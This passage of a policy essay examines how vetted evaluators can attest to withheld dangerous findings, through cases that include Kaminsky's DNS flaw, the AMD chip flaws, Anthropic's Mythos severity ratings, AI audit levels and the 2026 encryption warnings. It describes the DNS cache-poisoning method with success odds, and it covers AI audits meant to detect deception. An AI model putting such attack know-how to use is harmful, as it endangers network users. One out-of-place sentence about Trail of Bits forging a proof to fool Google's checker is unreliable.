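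The machine-checked proof established how the attack's running time grows, but showing that the attack was impractical at the sizes in use took a separate calculation. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need, so the reassuring estimate already accounts for some effort to improve the attack.

### A toxin that existing antitoxin could neutralise

Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known. Scientists classify them by which antitoxin neutralises them, and until 2013 they had recognised seven types, A to G. That year, researchers at California's health department reported an eighth, type H, from a case of botulism in a baby. They withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it.

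Pellett, Tepp and colleagues explain in *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (2016) that antitoxin, given early, is the only drug treatment that makes botulism milder and recovery faster. Even without antitoxin, supportive care greatly reduces the death rate. A toxin that resisted every antitoxin would therefore be much worse than other botulinum toxins, but many patients with access to intensive care would probably survive.

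The evidence came from a standard test in mice. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, reports that neither a mixture of antitoxins against individual types nor the US Army's antitoxin against all seven types neutralised the toxin. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* reports that a research antitoxin also failed, even at a ratio of 595 to 1.

In 2015, other researchers, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin, reported that an existing antitoxin against type A did neutralise the toxin. The bacteria also made a type B toxin, and a combination of research antitoxins against types A and B also worked, at ratios between 20 to 1 and 200 to 1, well below the ratio that had failed before. Genetic comparisons showed that the supposed eighth type was a hybrid of types A and F. Pellett and colleagues, also at Wisconsin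 and the CDC, called it type FA.

The review reports that, in the later results, antitoxins neutralised the toxin 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than the toxins used for comparison, depending on the antitoxin. Whether that matters to a patient depends on how much more antitoxin a normal dose contains than the patient needs. A hundredfold surplus would comfortably cover a twentyfold loss of efficiency but not a five-hundredfold one. Finding that an antitoxin works is much better news than finding that none does, but it leaves open whether a normal dose would be enough.

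It took more tests to find out whether an antitoxin would neutralise the toxin in a living animal, and it helped that other people did them. The toxin's sequence had not changed between 2013 and 2015, and neither a hash of it nor a zero-knowledge proof about it could have answered that question.

Withholding the sequence was reasonable on the evidence available in 2013, because wrongly publishing it could have been much worse than wrongly withholding it. But withholding it may have kept the toxin looking more dangerous than it was. The sequence showed that the part of the toxin that attaches to nerve cells closely resembled type A's, which would have given outside experts a good reason to question the failed tests and try type A antitoxin again.

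### The board that changed its advice on bird flu

In autumn 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the government, reviewed two unpublished papers on the H5N1 bird-flu virus. One came from Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin. Both described modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people.

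The board wanted governments to know that H5N1 might be able to cause a pandemic, which had been uncertain until then. It also feared that the details would let someone make such a virus, so in December it recommended withholding them, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their results. They then revised both papers. NSABB met again on March 29 and 30, read the new versions, questioned the researchers and considered further information, some of it classified. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarifications.

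The majority reasoned that the papers did not seem to enable misuse in the near term, because the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous to the animals and able to spread between them through the air. It also cited new information about how the virus was evolving in nature, which suggested that the results could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Finally, it feared that other countries might become less willing to share useful health information if the United States held back its own.

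The six dissenters read Fouchier's data differently. They thought his modified viruses spread through the air and appeared to be as harmful as the original strain, so the paper could directly help someone endanger public health in the near term. They worried less about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less harmful strains. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that Kawaoka's hybrid virus killed none of the ferrets.

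The dissenters also had less confidence in the available defences. They thought disease surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread, so publishing the mutations might not help much. Natural viruses might also evolve differently from laboratory ones, and officials who focused on the published mutations could miss more important changes.

A virus must both spread well and cause serious illness to produce a deadly pandemic, so an evaluator who doubts either property will estimate much less severe harm. The clarified results convinced twelve members that Fouchier's viruses did not have both properties, but not the other six. All eighteen could read the complete paper, so full access could not settle their disagreement.

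Nearly three weeks after the vote, the government accepted the majority's advice. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, explained that the papers had clear value for public health and did not appear to enable direct misuse. Someone who knew only about that decision would not know that a third of the voters had opposed publishing Fouchier's results.

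The reversal is a little hard for outsiders to assess, because the board saw secret evidence and weighed benefits as well as harm. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka thought a better understanding of the public-health value had influenced the board. A board can therefore become more willing to publish without deciding that misuse would be less severe. Here the majority seems to have changed its mind about both the benefits and the harm.

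### Underrating an attack that looks impractical

The lattice attack, the toxin and the flu papers all looked less dangerous after someone examined them further. Three chosen cases cannot establish how often this happens with withheld findings. Judging a finding by its first version can also lead people to underrate it.

The estimated number of physical qubits needed to attack elliptic curves fell sharply before anyone had built the machine. An earlier estimate was 9 million, and Google's team later published one that was 18 times lower. Someone who had dismissed the threat because 9 million sounded absurd would have overestimated the requirement by that factor.

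The lattice attack needs a far bigger improvement, so it is much less likely to become practical soon. But its severity also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. If a message sent in 2030 must stay secret until 2045, a practical attack in 2040 exposes it, even if the encryption was changed in 2039. Signatures carry less of this risk, because a system can avoid later forgeries if it stops accepting the old signatures before the attack arrives. Ryan therefore considers it more urgent to replace methods for agreeing on keys than methods for signing.

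For encryption, the harm depends on whether the attack could become practical while today's messages still need protection. Suppose there is a 2% chance of that, and whoever read the recorded messages would then gain $50 billion at their owners' expense. The expected loss is $1 billion, even though nobody can run the attack today. These numbers are invented, and experts could reasonably disagree about the 2% by a factor of ten in either direction, but it would be wrong to set the chance at zero because the present version is galactic.

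Defences can also look stronger than they are. Aaronson took some comfort that deployed systems do not seem to rely on structured lattices alone. Google's Chrome browser, for example, combines ML-KEM with an older method, X25519, so an attacker has to break both. This protects well against an attack that breaks ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, but helps little against the new one. X25519 uses an elliptic curve, and any quantum computer large enough to run an improved lattice attack could almost certainly break that too.

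CIRG encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. To protect against a quantum attacker, the second scheme would also have to resist quantum computers. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, one candidate is HQC, which does not rely on lattices and which NIST has already chosen as a backup standard.

An evaluator can guard against underrating a finding by naming the developments that would change the assessment. The NSABB majority did this when it warned that adding information about how to make a virus both highly harmful and transmissible would require a new decision. For the lattice attack, the assessment would change if someone published a version whose required computation grows much more slowly with rank. CIRG would then need to recalculate its estimate for ML-KEM, even if the new version also required too much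 computation to run.

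## How vetted evaluators attest to danger without publishing the finding

Only someone who has read a finding can estimate its novelty, uplift or severity well. A holder who won't publish a finding can still let a few vetted evaluators read it in confidence. These are outside people or bodies that others trust to judge withheld findings. An evaluator's public statement about such a finding is called an attestation.

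### What the evaluators do and what they should tell the public

Suppose Priya wants people to take her mail-server attack seriously while the vendor works on a fix. An attestation would take five steps:

1. Someone chooses the evaluators. If Priya does this alone, she may pick people who are easy to impress, so the vendor or a neutral body should have a say.
2. The evaluators promise secrecy and receive the document, its random value and the attack code. By recomputing the hash, they can confirm that this is the document Priya committed to.
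3. They run their own tests, on servers they set up themselves. Otherwise Tom could fool them by demonstrating his attack on his own altered copy.
4. Each evaluator writes down a judgement before hearing the others, so that one confident person cannot sway the rest. Priya may correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker, but she may not change the conclusions.
5. The evaluators publish a statement.

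The statement "Experts have confirmed the finding" would be nearly useless, because readers could not tell which of the five claims the experts had confirmed. A useful statement covers the points in this table, whose right-hand column is invented.

| Point | What Priya's evaluators might write |
|---|---|
| What they saw | The full forty pages and the working code |
| What they tested | The attack on six clean servers; it worked on the three with the calendar feature on |
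| Claims they support | The attack works, and it would greatly help a skilled criminal group; no opinion on whether criminals already have it |
| Confidence | Almost certain that it works, about 70% sure that most users are exposed for at least a month |
| Dissent | One of the five thinks common alarm systems would stop most attempts |
| Payment and conflicts | Priya paid each of them $5,000 in advance, and one used to work with her |

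"No opinion" matters a lot here. If the evaluators leave the point out, many readers will assume that they checked it.

### Dan Kaminsky and the critics he briefed

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name like example.com into the numerical address of a computer. Anyone who could corrupt DNS answers could send people to a fake bank or read their email.

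When a DNS server doesn't know an address, it asks another server and attaches a random number from about 65,000 possibilities. An attacker can race to send a forged reply before the real one arrives, but the forgery must contain the right number. *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (MIT Technology Review, 2008) explains that an attacker who lost the race usually had to wait, because the server stored the real answer for anywhere from seconds to days. Kaminsky avoided the wait by making the server look up names that did not exist, such as 1.google.com and then 2.google.com. Each name started a new race, and a winning forgery could also replace the address of google.com itself.

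Suppose the attacker can fit 100 forged replies into each race. One race succeeds with probability 100/65,536, or about 0.15%. A thousand races succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^1000 ≈ 78%

Kaminsky's test attacks took as little as ten seconds. After the repair, an attacker had to guess a second random value as well. This raised the number of possible combinations to about four billion and cut the chance of success in a thousand races to roughly one in 43,000.

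On March 31, Kaminsky demonstrated the attack to 16 people from the main makers of DNS software, who agreed to release patches together on July 8. He then announced that a serious flaw existed, asked other researchers not to speculate about it, and promised to give the details at a conference on August 6.

Many experts resented this. Thomas Ptacek of the firm Matasano Security publicly doubted that there was much to the announcement and thought Kaminsky had repackaged a weakness known since the 1990s (McMillan, 2008, *Hackers gang up on Kaminsky over DNS*). He suspected that Kaminsky was in Lena's position. The people who had to install the repair were in a worse position, because it didn't work properly with some company firewalls and they couldn't weigh that problem against a flaw whose details were secret. One network administrator complained that people in his job "cannot tell our executives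 'trust Dan'" (Davis, 2008, *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web*).

Two people who had already heard the details vouched for Kaminsky. Paul Vixie, whose organisation made the most widely used DNS software, told McMillan that this was a different problem from one reported three years earlier. But Vixie had organised the response with Kaminsky, so a suspicious outsider had some reason to discount his word. David Dagon, a DNS researcher, argued that the world's DNS vendors would not have released fixes at the same time for no reason. This was a good argument that anyone could weigh without knowing the details.

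On July 9 Kaminsky explained the flaw by telephone to Ptacek and two other security experts, Dino Dai Zovi and Rich Mogull, after they promised to keep it secret until August 6. Ptacek retracted his criticism the same day, telling McMillan, "He has the goods." Ptacek still thought the attack built on earlier research, but said it made an old technique extremely easy to use. He was therefore attesting to the counterfactual uplift he had doubted, and he had to admit a public mistake to do it.

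The secret lasted another 12 days. On July 21 Halvar Flake, a researcher whom Kaminsky had not briefed, read some introductory material on DNS and published a guess. *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008) describes the guess as close but incomplete. Matasano's blog then published a full explanation. Ptacek apologised and explained that the firm had prepared the article for the day of the official disclosure and had posted it by mistake. CircleID's *DNS Security Flaw Secret Leaked Prior to Set Date* reproduces his apology, in which he also acknowledged that the firm had inadvertently verified another researcher's results. Matasano took the article down, but copies had already spread.

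Within days, Metasploit, a project that writes sample attacks for security testing, released two that used the flaw. About a week after the leak, an attacker used the method on an AT&T server in Texas to send people trying to reach Google to an imitation site full of the attacker's ads.

Briefing the critics still looks like the right decision, because it removed the most prominent objection to an urgent patch a day after the patch came out. Kaminsky reported that by August 6, service providers had protected more than 120 million broadband customers and 70% of Fortune 500 companies had installed the patch, although 30% to 40% of name servers were still vulnerable. Nobody can tell how much of this progress was due to Ptacek's retraction and how much to the press coverage. The leak ended the planned secrecy 16 days early, but some of those days would probably have been lost anyway because Flake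 was already close to working out the flaw.

The avoidable mistake was keeping a finished explanation where someone could publish it by accident. Evaluators can also leak a secret by confirming a stranger's guess. An attacker with ten theories about a flaw saves a lot of work if someone who knows the answer reacts to one of them. Evaluators should agree beforehand to refuse comment on every guess, right or wrong.

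The three could attest to the danger without approving of how Kaminsky handled it. Two days before the leak, Ptacek (2008) was still objecting in *Re: Speculation* to the request that other researchers keep quiet. At the August conference, Dai Zovi, who by then accepted that the flaw was serious, gave Kaminsky a joke award for the year's most overhyped bug.

### CTS Labs and the AMD chips

In March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known security company, announced 13 severe flaws in AMD processors. It published no working details and had given AMD only a day's notice. It also disclosed that it might have a financial interest in the share prices of the companies it reported on, according to PC Gamer's *AMD downplays the severity of recent security allegations related to Ryzen*.

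Before the announcement, CTS Labs paid Trail of Bits to review its findings. Trail of Bits later forged a proof to fool Google's checking program. On the day of the announcement, Trail of Bits' head, Dan Guido, wrote on Twitter that the bugs were real "regardless of the hype" and that the attack code worked, as Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018) reported.

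Two days later, the firm published a fuller account, Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018), which covers most of what an attestation should contain. The firm disclosed that CTS Labs had paid its standard rates and supplied the documents and code. It had run the code on real hardware and seen it work, but it left the final assessment of impact to AMD. It had advised CTS Labs to disclose the flaws through a CERT, an organization that coordinates repairs, and had taken no part in what CTS Labs did instead. It saw no immediate risk to most users, because an attacker would need administrator rights on the machine and much more work to build usable tools.

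AMD argued that an intruder with administrator rights, which give nearly complete control of a computer, could already mount many other attacks, according to ADMIN Magazine's *News for Admins*. Tod Beardsley of the security firm Rapid7 made a similar point to Axios, saying that one of the flaws seemed to amount to a user installing malicious software on the chip that starts the computer, which ordinary protections would usually prevent.

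This is an argument about counterfactual uplift, and the answer depends on what the intruder wants. Someone with administrator rights who wants to copy the files on a machine will almost always succeed without the CTS flaws, so p0 and p1 are both close to 100%. But Trail of Bits found that the flaws would also let an intruder hide code inside a separate security processor, where ordinary security software would not detect it and it could survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Few intruders could do that otherwise. The flaws therefore added little for an ordinary thief but perhaps a great deal for a spy who wanted to stay for years. CTS Labs could fairly call the flaws serious even if AMD could also fairly say that most customers had little to fear.

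The public discussion was less careful. When AnandTech's *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs* asked how the company validated findings that it would not let customers reproduce, CTS Labs answered that Trail of Bits had the full code and had verified every claim. Someone who had just read CTS Labs' alarming announcement could easily think this included its warnings of danger. Tenable's *AMD Flaws Acknowledged* notes that the episode would have been hard to take seriously without Trail of Bits' confirmation. That was a sensible reaction to an unknown company with a possible stake in AMD's share price. But once people know that experts have confirmed something, they tend to forget how limited the confirmation was.

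A little over a week after the announcement, AMD confirmed the flaws, which ended any serious doubt that they existed, but the argument about how dangerous they were continued. CTS Labs accused AMD of playing the flaws down and predicted that some repairs would take months instead of weeks. SecurityWeek reported that more and more independent researchers had confirmed the flaws, while many in the industry still thought CTS Labs had greatly exaggerated their severity.

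Trail of Bits could not control how its client described its work, but an evaluator could use a contract to require the client to publish the full summary with any mention of the review. The evaluator could also release that summary at the same time as the client's announcement. Guido's short message that the bugs were real had two days to circulate before the firm published its view of the risk.

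### When paid reviewers agree with a rating

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had reports of thousands of apparent software flaws that it could not yet describe in public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain that Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check the reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. In 198 reviewed reports, the contractors' severity rating matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and was within one level of it 98% of the time. If those rates held for the rest, Anthropic would have over a thousand additional critical flaws and thousands of additional high-severity ones.

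The agreement is evidence that the model was not inventing flaws, but both percentages are easier to achieve than they look. Anthropic uses four levels (low, medium, high and critical) and sent the contractors the flaws that had seemed most severe. If the model rates a flaw "high", a contractor who answers "medium" or "critical" is still within one level, so only "low" or a rejection falls outside that range.

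Exact agreement is also more likely by chance when most of the answers are the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the model and the contractors each rated 80% of the flaws "high" and 20% "critical". If each assigned those labels at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% of the flaws. The observed 89% is much better than 68%, but less impressive than it would be if chance agreement were zero. If the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own, some may also have gone along with it.

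In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a larger check. Six outside security firms, with some help from the company, had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. The reviewers found that 90.6% were real but confirmed 62.4% as high or critical, which is 69% of the real ones. The two checks measured slightly different things, and the April sample may have included some flaws with lower ratings. Still, if reviewers had agreed with the model as often as in April, far more than 69% of the real flaws should have kept their rating.

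The evidence supported the claim about quantity better than the claim about accuracy. The model had by then rated 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as high or critical, and extrapolating from the May rate, nearly 3,900 of them would deserve that rating. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that, as of May 22, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidate flaws of all severities.

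Maintainers judged the findings more harshly than the contractors did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for the flaws on Anthropic's public ledger that both the model and the maintainer had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, and maintainers may prefer not to call their own mistakes critical. But they also know which parts of a program an outsider can reach, which a contractor with a single report may not.

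A severity rating mainly describes what a flaw would let an attacker do, and none of these ratings measures danger in the full sense. Two raters can agree on severity while knowing nothing about the flaw's novelty, its uplift or the number of people exposed. Their agreement is even weaker evidence on those points, because both could be ignorant of the same fact.

### Standing bodies

Kaminsky, CTS Labs and Anthropic each chose their own evaluators. With a standing body of evaluators, the holder of a finding could avoid having to recruit them in a hurry, and the public could avoid wondering why the holder chose those particular people.

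CIRG, the panel of cryptographers that assessed Anthropic's lattice attack, is the newest example. Steve Weis, the Anthropic researcher who factored RSA-896, announced it on X in late November 2026. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that he described it as independent and "not an Anthropic group". Its site lists 21 members, mostly university researchers, who serve in a personal capacity. CIRG offers advice on how to disclose a broken cryptosystem and communicate with the people affected.

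The group has plenty of expertise but few published rules. Otto found nothing on its site about how it chooses incidents, how it publishes its findings, or whether it has any formal authority. CIRG wrote in its first statement that "several of us" had received Anthropic's results early, so it is unclear how many of the 21 members had studied them. It did not mention payment, conflicts of interest or disagreement among members. The board that reviewed the bird-flu papers, by contrast, published its split vote.

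These gaps did little harm this time, because Anthropic released its papers on the same day and any cryptographer could check the group's reasoning. They would matter much more if the finding stayed secret. Some members work on lattice cryptography, so they are among the best people to judge an attack on it, but they may also want the field to survive. The group could easily disclose this in a sentence.

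Government AI institutes test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), gives the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as examples. Such institutes have sometimes seen internal documents or a model's private reasoning, which most outside evaluators don't get to see. They can also speak about a model that the public cannot use. The UK institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

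But participation is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access. An institute that publishes an embarrassing result may worry about losing that access. A government can also have its own reasons for silence. Before their December 2026 warning about cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, according to OpenAI.

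Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private firms and nonprofits, with governments setting the rules and punishing negligent auditors. They doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits (Fortune, 2026). AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder, which is a possible conflict of interest.

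The proposal grades audits by how much an outsider can rely on them, using four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Some honest mistakes |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to a system's internals, safety documents, staff interviews | More mistakes, including in company practices |
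| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any concern | Subtle mistakes and some deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and management | Any deception large enough to matter |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 audits the best of current practice. They recommended level 1 for advanced AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought nobody could yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

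The levels describe how much a reader must still take on a company's word, and the same idea can be applied to a withheld finding. Readers might have to take very little on trust about Priya's attack, since an evaluator with clean servers could expose a fake in a few days. They would have to take much more on trust from a company claiming to hold 5,000 serious flaws. If the company picks the 50 that an evaluator sees, the evaluator can judge all 50 correctly and still be wrong about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call a similar mistake in AI audits portfolio blindness, where an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. The evaluator could prevent this by choosing the 50 flaws at random from a list the company had already committed to.

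### Access, independence and freedom to speak

| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Freedom to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminsky's critics | A telephone briefing | Kaminsky chose them, but Ptacek had publicly doubted him | A verdict at once, details only after August 6 |
| Trail of Bits in 2018 | Full report and working code | CTS Labs paid the firm | Published its own statement, including unwelcome parts |
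| Anthropic's contractors | Reports on individual flaws | Anthropic paid them | Anthropic published the totals |
| CIRG | Full results, two weeks early for some members | Members serve personally; no statement on conflicts | Published its own statement |
| Government AI institutes | Sometimes internal documents | Public bodies that need companies' cooperation | Can publish results, within limits on secret material |
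| Proposed level 2 auditor | Internals, documents and staff | Disclosed finances and waiting periods between industry and audit jobs | Public summary, full report to the company's board |

It is hard to find an evaluator with both access and independence, because the holder of a finding would rather confide in people it trusts. Payment is a smaller problem than it looks, provided the evaluator discloses it and gets paid whatever the verdict. CTS Labs paid Trail of Bits, and Trail of Bits still told the public that most users faced no immediate risk. A volunteer who hopes for a job with the holder could easily be more biased than a consultant on a fixed fee.

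The evaluator's freedom to speak probably matters most. If an evaluator may publish only with the holder's approval, the public will hear when a finding is judged dangerous but never when it is judged unremarkable. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. For a withheld finding, the simplest such term would be to announce publicly, before the evaluators see anything, who they are and the date by which they will publish a verdict. If that date passes without a verdict, people can draw their own conclusions.

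### How far an attestation should move a reader

A reader can put rough numbers on this with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the finding is dangerous ÷ its chance if the finding is harmless)

As an invented example, suppose that 30% of the findings that holders announce as dangerous are dangerous. An evaluator flags 90% of the dangerous ones as dangerous, but also 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such findings, the evaluator flags 270 of the 300 dangerous ones and 140 of the 700 harmless ones. Of the 410 flagged findings, 270 are dangerous, or about 66%.

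The evaluator's judgment that the finding is dangerous raises the chance of danger from 30% to about 67%, which still leaves a one in three chance that the finding is harmless. If the evaluator had called it harmless, the chance of danger would have dropped to about 5%.

Other kinds of evidence move the reader by different amounts.

| Evidence | Chance if dangerous | Chance if harmless | Chance of danger afterwards |
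|---|---|---|---|
| The holder posts a hash | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| An evaluator confirms only that the finding works | 98% | 60% | 41% |
| An evaluator calls it dangerous | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| A tough critic calls it dangerous | 70% | 5% | 86% |
| At least one of three evaluators calls it dangerous | 99.9% | 49% | 47% |

Posting a hash of a finding is barely evidence of danger, because people with harmless findings can post one just as easily. Confirmation that the finding works is slightly stronger evidence, but many harmless findings also work. Guido's first message about the AMD chips was evidence of roughly this strength for someone who knew nothing else. A tough critic like Ptacek misses more real dangers than an ordinary evaluator, but he so rarely raises a false alarm that his agreement is stronger evidence of danger.

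In the last row, a holder quietly consults three evaluators and publishes a verdict only if one of them says "dangerous". Each has an 80% chance of correctly dismissing a harmless finding, but all three will do so only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. The other 49% of the time, the holder gets a "dangerous" verdict to publish. A reader who knows about only one evaluator will think the chance of danger is 66% when it is really 47%.

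Two reports of "dangerous" would raise the chance of danger to about 90% if the evaluators' mistakes were unrelated. That condition is getting harder to meet. *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* describes two papers that solved the same open problem in July 2026 and appeared three hours and 18 minutes apart. Both credited the core ideas to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Those papers contained new proofs, but evaluators can share a model in the same way. If two evaluators ask the same model what resources an attack would require, and its answers omit the same obstacle, the second opinion adds almost nothing and the chance stays near 66%. Evaluators should therefore name any AI model they relied on, and a second evaluator should use a different one or do the calculation by hand.

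## Attestation without public proof in the December 2026 encryption warnings

In the first week of December 2026, US and British agencies and two AI companies told the public that AI research had exposed weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. They did not say which cryptography, and their statements included no hash or zero-knowledge proof, so outsiders had to judge the danger from the wording and from how much they trusted the speakers.

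### Five days of statements

On December 2 the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

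The same day, the NSA separately urged the owners of National Security Systems, which hold classified information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's push. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

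Anthropic had published its attack on lattice cryptography two days before the agencies' warnings, and at first outsiders could not tell whether the warnings referred to it. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told journalists that the agencies' discovery concerned other algorithms and was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

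Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI followed with a joint statement on December 5. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics" of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them to the US government. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines.

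Two news reports gave more details on December 6. Axios described private talks, beginning in the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that their AI was progressing far faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption (Constantin, 2026, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*). The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

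Citing two unnamed sources, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering new rules for AI-powered cryptography research, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The rules might require researchers to hold US security clearances and give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether they would be binding. Its sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, and that Anthropic's pause began in October.

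By then, neither the companies nor the government had said which standards were affected, or whether the discoveries weakened them or broke them completely, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026).

### Which claim each sentence supports

These statements cover all five of the claims packed into "we found something dangerous", but very unevenly.

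| Who and what | Claim | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies: companies disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use | Existence, truth | Which cryptography, and how much weaker it is |
| Whitehouse: the discovery is "valid" | Truth | Who checked it, and how |
| Whitehouse: the discovery is "new" | Novelty | New to whom |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: each found weaknesses separately | Existence, truth | Whether anyone else has found them |
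| Whitehouse: he does not expect criminals to be able to exploit it | Uplift | How much it would help a state |
| Axios: the labs could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | Uplift | How much power, and what it would be for |
| US agencies: no "immediate and widespread threat" | Severity | Whether a few targets are in danger now |

There is good evidence that the result exists and is true. Two competing companies gave the same account, and both have moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. A company might exaggerate a discovery to make its models look impressive, but it would be less likely to rush an expensive engineering project for that reason.

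"New" is much harder to interpret. Whitehouse might have meant that the discovery was new to the NCSC, new to published science, or new to every intelligence agency in the world. Attackers' baseline p0 depends on the last of these, and he could not be certain what hostile agencies already knew.

Some people suspect that the NSA already knew of the attack. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, points out that in 2015 the NSA dropped P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve, from its approved list but kept a larger curve and brought back RSA. The NSA said it was preparing for quantum computers, which Wang thinks is a poor explanation because quantum computers threaten all three. The argument is suggestive, but the NSA might also have kept old methods because many of its systems still used them, which is roughly the reason it gave for RSA.

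The companies' own statement gives a better reason to doubt that the discovery will stay secret. If two laboratories found such weaknesses separately within months, a third could too, and the companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The Axios sentence about computing power could mean that the labs have an attack that would take an enormous number of computers to run. In that case, p1 is already above p0 for anyone with the method and enough money. Or it could mean that the labs would need the computing power to let their models search for a better attack, which nobody has yet found. Then there is no finished method to steal, and the models may be the most dangerous thing the labs hold.

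### "Significant" but not "immediate and widespread"

On December 2, the NSA described the threat differently to two audiences. In its own notice, it wrote that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). In the joint statement it signed with the other agencies, it did not call the threat significant and said only what the threat was not.

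Both descriptions can be true. To deny that a threat is "immediate and widespread" is to deny only the combination. At least three situations fit:

- A rich state can run the attack today, but only against a few targets.
- The attack will eventually threaten nearly everyone, but nobody can run it for years.
- The attack threatens a few targets, and not for years.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, suggests that the agencies may mean an attack that is barely practical. Few organisations could afford such an attack now, but it could spread later if someone improved it.

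The difference in audience could explain most of the difference in tone. Someone who runs a military network has to keep secrets for decades from the world's best-funded intelligence agencies. An attack that costs $100 million per key is a significant threat to such a network but no threat to someone checking a bank balance.

Later speakers changed the wording again. Whitehouse said that "there is no immediate threat", which would rule out the first situation. But he expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", so it is unclear how literally he meant it. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", which does not rule out an immediate threat to a government.

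Few people read official statements closely, and those who read the NSA's closely still disagreed about what it meant. Matthew Garrett, a security developer, wrote that others had taken it to mean "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" or "It depends" (Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*).

### What outside experts could work out

On December 3, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, offered three possible explanations for the warnings. He thought no public information made any of them more or less likely.

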